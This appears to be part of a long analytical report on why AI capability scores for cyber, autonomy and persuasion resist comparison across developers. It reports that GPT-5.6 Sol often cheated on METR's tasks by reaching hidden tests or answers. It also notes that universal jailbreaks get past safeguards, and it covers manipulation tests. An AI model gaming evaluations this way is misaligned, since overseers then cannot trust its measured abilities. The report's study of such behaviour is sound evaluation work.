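When a cyber test is run with safeguards on, refusals count as failures, so the score measures what an ordinary user could get from the product. Turning the safeguards off gives a score closer to what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them.

According to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card 中文版* (2026), an unofficial Chinese translation of Anthropic's report, the company tested the final snapshot with its safeguards on unless the report states otherwise. It made an exception for automated biology tests, running several snapshots, including helpful-only versions, and reporting the highest score. The Future of Life Institute's sheet mentions no such exception for cyber. If the default applied to the cyber tests, some of Opus 4.7's failures on the Firefox test might have been refusals. Refusals can't have had much effect on Cybench, where the model failed only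 4% of the time.

OpenAI tested both a launch checkpoint and one with reduced refusals, and Meta counted refusals during its capability tests. Both approaches help readers distinguish refusal from inability, but OpenAI's shows more directly what the model can do when it refuses less.

A released product may have different safeguards for different users. Zvi notes that users of Claude Opus 5 can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for an exemption that allows more activities. Readers would therefore learn little about what approved users can do from a test under the default settings.

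The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested. These jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. Of two models released six months apart, one took the institute's experts ten minutes to jailbreak and the other took more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found much less progress on safeguards in other areas. A low cyber score with safeguards on is therefore some evidence about casual misuse but poor evidence about what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

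While training Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce the model's cyber abilities without affecting its other abilities. The Decoder reports that the company also added safeguards that block risky requests. Switching off the safeguards would not reverse the change in training. The model was more capable in general than its predecessor but had roughly the same cyber results, so the experiments may have had some effect. An ordinary test can't show whether further training could restore any cyber ability the model lost, and the UK AI Security Institute often has no access to the interfaces it would need for such training.

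### Re-testing instead of compiling

The Future of Life Institute collects scores that developers produced under different conditions. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK AI Security Institute instead presents results from its own tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023. It ran each task ten times per model unless it noted otherwise, and calculated uncertainty from how much a model's success rate varied across tasks.

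In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the figure was 50%. In 2025, the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which it defines as one that typically requires at least ten years of experience. A compiler could hardly reconstruct this trend from company reports, because the companies changed their tests over the period.

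The institute doesn't name any models or companies in its results and states that it does not aim to compare them. In a chart of performance on a cyber range, each row is an anonymous model. So readers can't use the report to check a developer's own figures or fill a blank in the AI Safety Index. The institute also withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

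The anonymity may be one condition of access, since companies sometimes let the institute test models before release, although the report doesn't give this as a reason. But the institute did name Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 when it published their results on the 32-step range.

Re-testing doesn't remove every difference between models. Some versions the institute tested had different safeguards from the public ones. The institute also plots each model by its original release date, even when it tested a later checkpoint, which may make progress look slower than it was. The report defines an "apprentice" as someone with less than one year of experience in its list of milestones, but one to three years in its glossary. It measures the length of cyber tasks that models complete half the time, whereas a later post by the institute uses an 80% success rate, so the two sets of lengths don't belong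 in one series.

Other groups re-test models and name them. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* covers models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each combination of model and agent software gets three runs on each challenge, with no internet access, and Wiz keeps the best result. The models were not all tested with the same agent software, because one of the four agents, Codex, ran only with GPT models. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has a commercial interest in the field, but its scoring is automatic and leaves little room for favouritism.

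*Systematic Capability Benchmarking* found that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the 200 NYU challenges, the most of any model tested, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 52%. Anthropic reported a score of 89% at pass@1 for Opus 4.5 on Cybench. Both tests consist of capture-the-flag challenges, but the challenges, tools and prompts all differed, and we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributed to the 30-point gap. The 59% and 52% can be ranked against each other because one team produced both in the same way.

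### Saturation and newer tests

By spring 2026, Cybench could no longer separate Anthropic's best models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had perfect scores. Opus 4.7 scored 96%, but a four-point gap on 35 challenges is weak evidence of a difference in ability. GPT-5.5 had also saturated OpenAI's capture-the-flag set, at least at pass@12.

The scoring rule can make a test saturate sooner. At pass@12, a task counts as fully solved once the model succeeds in five of 16 runs, so further improvement on that task doesn't raise the score. OpenAI could get more information from the same runs by also publishing pass@1. Reporting tokens per success would help even when a model solves every task, since more people can afford an attack that costs a tenth as much.

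Anthropic has moved to harder cyber tests. Its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 lists five evaluations: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym. Cybench and CyberGym are no longer included. The change is sensible for judging a new model, but someone compiling an index can't compare old and new models on the same scale unless somebody runs the new tests on older models or the old tests on new ones.

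Partial credit matters more on hard tests. Anthropic's Firefox test of Opus 4.7 had 250 runs, five in each of 50 categories, and gave half a point for partial control and a full point for a complete attack. A model with 100 partial successes would score 20%, the same as a much more dangerous model with 50 complete ones. According to Zvi, Opus 5 had almost as many partial successes on the Firefox test as the Mythos model, but its rate of full success was only about halfway between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos. On OSS-Fuzz, an internal test in which the model looks for flaws without guidance, Opus 5 identified them about as well as Mythos but turned far fewer into working attacks.

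CyScenarioBench may restore some comparability between companies. Irregular had already used it to test GPT-5.5, and Anthropic has now added it to its report. The two results could share a column if the testers used the same version of the benchmark and a similar budget, with the models' safeguards in the same state.

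## Autonomy tests, RE-Bench and METR's time horizon

Many published autonomy tests concern AI research, because a model that could do this work without human help might speed up the development of its successors. As in cyber evaluations, software scores most of the tasks, and the results depend on the number of attempts and the budget allowed. Autonomy testers also need to know how long each task takes a person and decide how to handle models that cheat.

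### RE-Bench and its human comparison

Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench in 2024. It consists of seven research-engineering tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. Each task comes with a starting solution that works poorly, and the researchers also have a strong reference solution, which they keep from the participant. They convert every result to a common scale:

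normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

On RE-Bench, the starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. If their raw results are 40 and 60, a result of 50 scores 0.5 and a result of 65 scores 1.25. A score of 0.5 therefore means half the reference solution's improvement over the starting solution, not half the tasks solved.

For the human baseline, 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. Whether the experts outscored the AI agents depended on the time allowed. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. An index entry that reads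 "above human level" would therefore be correct only for the two-hour budget.

### Two RE-Bench scores that changed with the method

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists a score of 0.24 for the model on a subset of RE-Bench, and 0.21 for its predecessor, the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (often called Claude 3.6 Sonnet). But METR had already obtained 0.51 from the older model on the same subset.

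Scores differed ten times as much between the two testers as between the two models. If a compiler took the older model's score from METR and the newer model's from Anthropic, Claude's ability would appear to have halved in one generation.

Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but it didn't explain the difference. One likely cause is the number of attempts. Anthropic gave its models one attempt at each task, although it had earlier planned to allow ten, while Wijk and colleagues kept the best of several. METR may also have had a better scaffold. Measuring how much each contributed would require runs that change one at a time.

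The number of attempts clearly explains the second case. Google DeepMind first reported a RE-Bench score of about 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score allowing several attempts and got about 0.72.

Such a large increase is possible when most attempts fail and a few do very well. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, scoring 0 on eight, 0.7 on one and 0.8 on the last. Its average score is 0.15 and its best is 0.8. The pass@k formula doesn't apply because RE-Bench scores attempts on a scale rather than as pass or fail, but keeping the best attempt has a similar effect.

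The higher figure is probably the better guide to how useful the model would be on these tasks. An engineer who wants faster code can run the model many times, time each result and keep the fastest. This doesn't work for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out which choice was best. The extra attempts use time and computing power, so a fair comparison would give people the same total amount of each. If Google DeepMind had set a warning level of 0.5, the counting rule alone would have determined whether Gemini reached it.

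### How METR calculates a time horizon

A RE-Bench score shows how good a model's solution is, but not how long a task the model can handle. METR's time horizon measures that length on software, machine learning and cyber security tasks, some of which come from RE-Bench. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates with new results, describes the method.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average on which very slow attempts have less influence. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time, which can be written as

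P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, and the model itself usually finishes several times faster than a person.

The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that *b* is about 0.58, which means the model would succeed on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

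The choice of success rate can change which model ranks higher. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated that the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, far below that of Anthropic's Opus 4.5. But its 80% horizon was 32 minutes, five minutes longer than Opus 4.5's. Opus 4.5 was more likely to complete long tasks and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was slightly more reliable on short ones, though the uncertainty in both 80% estimates is much larger than five minutes.

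Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task of that length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The human times are uncertain too. METR thinks its estimates are probably longer than a professional would need for equivalent work in a familiar job, because the contractors are new to each task. Leaving out failed attempts may make the estimates too short for the hardest tasks, where only the fastest people finish.

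### How one model's horizon changed

METR (2026) replaced its original task set in January with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute.

The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. On the old tasks, the new software had lowered it to 270 minutes, so the increase came from the change of tasks and from chance. The new estimate is also more precise, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes instead of 110 to 1,268.

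But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the others. The longest tasks largely determine the horizons of the best models. The interval comes from resampling the tasks and runs, so it wouldn't account for a consistent error in the estimated human times.

The estimates for other models changed more. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 91 times on the new ones. A compiler who divided the new Opus figure by the old GPT-4 figure would get 59, which is wrong for both sets. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, partly because the revised figures for older and newer models are further apart.

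On 3 March, within weeks of the first revision, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The best models succeed on most of the tasks, so there are few failures on long tasks to constrain the far end of the curve, and a small change in the curve's slope can move the 50% point a long way.

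The correction lowered METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 17%, from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Aigazine reported the first figure, with an interval from six to 98 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a later forecasting essay, gives the second. Both figures are still online, and neither writer made a mistake. The January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 also predates the correction. A full 20% cut would reduce it to 256 minutes, below the original 289.

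Even METR's own page contains figures from different versions. Its chart uses the version 1.1 tasks, but an FAQ answer still gives the old estimate of GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes.

### What cheating did to GPT-5.6 Sol's result

METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the model cheated so often. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or answers instead of solving the problem. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold.

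METR usually counts these runs as failures, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Each of the three rules can bias the result. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving such runs out removes data from some of the most informative tasks. METR had no runs left for several long tasks.

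The usual rule at least matches how METR scored earlier models, and the 11.3 hours it gives is close to the 12 hours for Opus 4.6. But the scores are comparable only if METR catches the same share of cheating each time. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, which human reviewers then check. Any cheating they miss counts as success. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that agents had cheated in some long-task runs that at first appeared successful. The wording of the prompt and the task can also affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could change the measured horizon by forbidding shortcuts more clearly.

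METR called none of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI ability. A compiler who listed 11.3 hours as the basis for this conclusion would misreport METR's reasoning, because METR deliberately did not rely on that number.

The table lists the 50% horizons for three models under different methods.

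| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Task set | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | Original | Before the March correction |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.1 | Before the March correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 14.5 h | 6 h to 98 h | 1.1 | Before the March correction |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | – | 1.1 | After the March correction |
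| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | 5 h to 40 h | 1.1 | Cheating counts as failure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 h | 13 h to 11,400 h | 1.1 | Runs with cheating left out |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over 270 h | – | 1.1 | Cheating counts as success |

To distinguish such values, a compiler needs to record the success rate, the version of the task set, the date of the calculation, the scaffold and token budget, the rule for cheating, and the interval. Noting how many of the long tasks have measured human times would also help. Since METR publishes its data and analysis code, a compiler can recalculate old entries after a correction.

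Some values shouldn't go into a ranking even with all these details. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A compiler could enter such results as "above 16 hours", because ranking two models beyond that point means very little.

### METR's results after June 2026

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 differently in September. It asked whether the model would "dramatically" accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR had ten business days of access and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

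In November, METR updated its time-horizon chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents test results for public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Horizons from the updated task set probably don't belong in the same column as those from Time Horizon 1.1, for the same reason that the January figures didn't belong with the earlier ones.

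The models did worse on the tasks that needed judgement. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, they were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Software can't score such work, so a test made up of automatically scored tasks leaves out a skill that AI research requires.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with work inside companies. Using data from Google and OpenAI, he estimates that their models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's trend using a general index of ability are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

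This is good evidence that a time horizon on clean, self-contained tasks doesn't transfer to ordinary work. But Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might need only a tenth of the time METR gives for a task. If the companies timed their tasks by such experts, a factor of 33 would shrink to about three. He also compares the companies' data with an extrapolation, since METR had not reliably measured horizons that long.

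OpenAI's internal figures are more useful for tracking change over time. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026), OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models.

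OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. The figures understate progress if staff delegate harder work as the models improve, and overstate it if staff learn to avoid tasks at which agents fail. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem, but models eventually saturate it.

### When judgement replaces the scores

Anthropic relied on a capability trend and staff judgement for its AI-research decision on Claude Opus 4.7. It treated task scores as supporting context because the tasks were saturated. Once models pass nearly all the tasks, further passes can't show whether the next model could do the work of a research team.

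OpenAI and Google DeepMind still listed tests. Readers can't run OpenAI's private tests, but they can check whether the score rises from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's tests came from RE-Bench, so an outsider with enough computing power could run them on a released Gemini model and dispute the company's result. Models could saturate the tests on either list, and a model that scores 0.72 on RE-Bench is already fairly close to the reference solutions.

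Anthropic's trend measure is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The company can plot each model's score against time and compare the recent slope with the earlier one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, the rate of progress has doubled. This comparison suits the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes that threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

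Anthropic invited METR to examine this claim. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. In passages that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

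These results fall on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, so whether it was crossed depends on what caused the acceleration. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the rate of progress doubled, AI's 80% share of the increase would alone have raised it to about 1.8 years of progress per year, just under the threshold. If the rate rose to 2.5 times its earlier level, the same share would have raised it to 2.2, just over the threshold.

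METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. But Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with its rivals, and he cites an analysis by two economists in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain. The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. According to Zvi, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Recent internal models weaken that argument, and including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

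Outsiders can't resolve this disagreement with the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted material. Rodriguez notes that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, which the verdict may depend on.

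Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other companies speed up their own AI research. This argument is fairly strong, because disclosing those details might worsen the risk that METR was assessing. It is weaker for evidence that would reveal only how much AI had helped, not how. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the selective release especially frustrated critics because METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. The redactions make it harder to defend METR against that criticism, since readers can't check whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

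Moving away from task scores was still reasonable. Outsiders can easily repeat a saturated test, but the result won't show whether a model can speed up research, and METR itself relied on other evidence when its tasks failed to measure GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could make its decision easier to check by publishing each model's index score, the benchmarks behind it and the slope that would change the decision. Some scores for internal models might have to stay secret, but a company can commit to a slope in advance without revealing any of them.

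An index with only a score column would leave Anthropic's cell blank or fill it with tests that did not determine the verdict. A better entry would give the verdict and its date, who made it, the two periods whose slopes they compared, whether the trend includes internal models, and the interval. It should also state which conclusions depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR's report has a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, which a compiler could use to fill that last field.

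## Persuasion tests and their uneven coverage

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) was an early attempt to test one company's models, Gemini 1.0, across several dangerous domains: persuasion and deception, cyber attack, self-proliferation and self-reasoning (whether a model can reason about and change its own set-up). For persuasion, the researchers had a model chat with paid participants and, depending on the experiment, try to talk them into giving some of their payment to charity, get them to click a link or run code without revealing why, or convince them of a false answer to a factual question. Phuong and colleagues found no strong dangerous capabilities in the models but reported early warning signs.

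Readers of that paper can tell what the model had to achieve and with whom. Later model reports often give much less detail. In its card for Grok 4.20, xAI covers persuasion in a few short paragraphs with a single score, from a game between two AI models. Several other companies report nothing on persuasion, partly because developers disagree about whether it belongs in a safety framework.

### How persuasion entered and left safety frameworks

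OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework as one of four tracked risks, alongside cyber attack, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. By April 2025, when OpenAI dropped the category, its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet the criteria. It doesn't specify which ones, although it refers to its definition of severe harm. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it deals with persuasion in other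 ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations.

Persuasion rarely kills people directly, but OpenAI could still have made it one of the new framework's "research categories," which are for capabilities that don't meet the criteria but still need work. OpenAI did this with nuclear and radiological risks but not with persuasion. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was definitely not okay with. A small part of persuasion remains in the research category for long-range autonomy, which mentions successful social engineering.

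OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with Californian and EU rules, does list "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three risk tiers for each of cyber, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Whether a compiler records OpenAI as covering manipulation therefore depends on which document they read, and neither document leads to a test score.

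Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction and added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A representative told the news site Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) says that as AI becomes part of everyday life, the company needs to know that people can't misuse it to manipulate others.

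Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls this threshold exploratory too. It recommends against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI also cited society's role, but as a reason to leave persuasion out.

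Anthropic's 2024 policy acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but made no commitment about it, on the grounds that the capability was not well enough understood. Meta's 2025 framework covered only cyber, chemical and biological risks. The AI Safety Index records that both companies have still done tests related to persuasion.

xAI does assess manipulation. xAI gives as its reason that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could produce disinformation on a large scale or "erode societal epistemology", meaning people's shared ability to work out what is true.

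### A word game between two models

xAI's test is MakeMeSay, the codeword game that Google DeepMind ran with human partners. The model can't use the codeword itself, and it loses if the partner guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns. xAI uses OpenAI's version, with its own older model Grok 3 Mini as the partner.

xAI reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, compared with 13% for Grok 4. The earlier figure for Grok 4, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), was 12%. Neither card gives the number of games, so readers can't tell whether the fall to 8% is more than chance.

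xAI calls the game "particularly simple" and concludes from Grok 4.20's poor result that the model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. This would be a good argument if the game were an easy version of real persuasion. But a model can steer a conversation towards a word without changing anybody's mind, and it can change somebody's mind without being good at word games. The score also depends on how easily Grok 3 Mini falls for the trick, and xAI provides no human baseline.

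### Experiments with expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers published the study in June with support from the UK AI Security Institute, where five of the eight authors work, and later added a follow-up survey.

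In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

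The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
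| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours, with a tool based on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI had a clear lead over every group, but the last two rows use different methods. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the 4.6-point lead over uncoached debaters from AI's average effect across three experiments, and the 4.1-point lead over coached debaters from its effect in the coaching experiment alone. When they compared the uncoached debaters only with the AI in those debaters' own experiment, the lead was 6.0 points. AI's lead was therefore smaller over coached debaters, at 4.1 points instead of 6.0, although the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be chance.

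Most of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a model may not need to be right to be persuasive. Reply length is part of elicitation, and a test that limits it could seriously understate what a model can do.

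In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the model as more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is a safer figure for an index than the ratio, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If their true effect were at the top of that range, the ratio would be less than two.

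In the follow-up survey, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, for a median of 14 minutes in the policy experiments. People may be harder to persuade when they haven't agreed to a long conversation, and they may trust a friend more than a stranger who writes quickly. The study shows that AI can beat expert persuaders under these conditions, but not that it could swing an election.

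### Whether developers use such evidence

Google DeepMind (2026) comes closest. Researchers measured participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a group without AI or to one of two groups with a model, and then measured their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. In one of the AI groups, the researchers explicitly instructed the model to steer people. The company presents this work alongside its manipulation threshold, but the threshold also requires severe harm, which no experiment of this kind can measure directly.

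OpenAI prefers monitoring, which leaves little role for such experiments before release. xAI relied on the word game MakeMeSay for Grok 4.20, one of the models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. xAI published its card in April, before the last experiment ended, so it could not have used the full results. The main estimates also pool several models and don't show how persuasive Grok 4.20 was on its own. Still, Grok 4.20 won 8% of its word games and belonged to a group of models that outperformed world-class debaters, which is a good reason not to treat MakeMeSay as a substitute for testing with people.

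### Why the scores can't share a column

Two further measures use similar labels. xAI's Grok 4 card has a row called "Manipulation" that contains a test of sycophancy, in which a user suggests a wrong answer and the tester checks whether the model goes along with it. This measures the user's influence on the model rather than the reverse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, measures how often models try to persuade people on harmful topics, whether or not they succeed.

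| Measure | Target of the influence | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | A person discussing a policy | Points of agreement, compared with a control group | About 13 for AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' study |
| Donations | A person with a £1 bonus | Pence, compared with a control group | 21.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MakeMeSay | Another AI model | Share of games won | 8% for Grok 4.20 |
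| Sycophancy | The tested model itself | Relative change in accuracy after a misleading hint | 0.07 for Grok 4 |
| Attempts to persuade | A conversation partner | Share of cases in which the model tries | Nearly all for Gemini 2.5 Pro on conspiracy theories |

No formula converts one of these results into another. A compiler could at least correct for guessing when comparing two formats of the same virology test, but a share of games won doesn't correspond to any number of pence. Even the two results from people may be unrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated.

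The index needs separate columns for attempts and success because, in Google DeepMind's study, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded. In the sense used in capability evaluations, a model is dangerous if it is very good at manipulating people when instructed to, even if it rarely tries otherwise, but not if it tries constantly and convinces nobody.

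Attitude scores are not always comparable either. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high, possibly because they had less room to move. Google DeepMind's researchers also found significant differences between the regions they tested. An entry for attitude change therefore needs the topic, the country, the starting attitudes, the control group and the time of measurement.

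### Company categories or a fixed list of harms

If an index uses OpenAI's own tracked categories as its rows, it has four rows for 2024, including persuasion. After the 2025 revision it has three: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI could fill every row in both years, so its coverage would look complete even though it had stopped testing specifically for persuasion. If the index kept a fixed row for persuasion, that row would be blank after the revision.

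The AI Safety Index didn't show OpenAI's gap until the July 2026 edition added a row for manipulation. A row kept in every edition could also show a change at xAI. Its Grok 4.6 card doesn't name persuasion or manipulation in its list of safety domains, although the broad heading "behaviors" might include them.

Somebody has to choose the harms on a fixed list, and a list from 2023 might leave out a risk that developers recognised later. Companies also file tests under different headings, so the compiler has to search the whole report. A blank entry doesn't show whether a company left out a domain for a stated reason or never considered it.

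Adding a field for how each company treats each harm, with dates and reasons, would solve the last problem. OpenAI's entry for persuasion could read: "Tracked until April 2025, then dropped as not meeting the criteria for severe risk. Listed as exploratory in a separate legal framework, with no risk tiers." Readers could then decide whether to accept OpenAI's reason and still see that there is no score.

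## From test scores to risk verdicts

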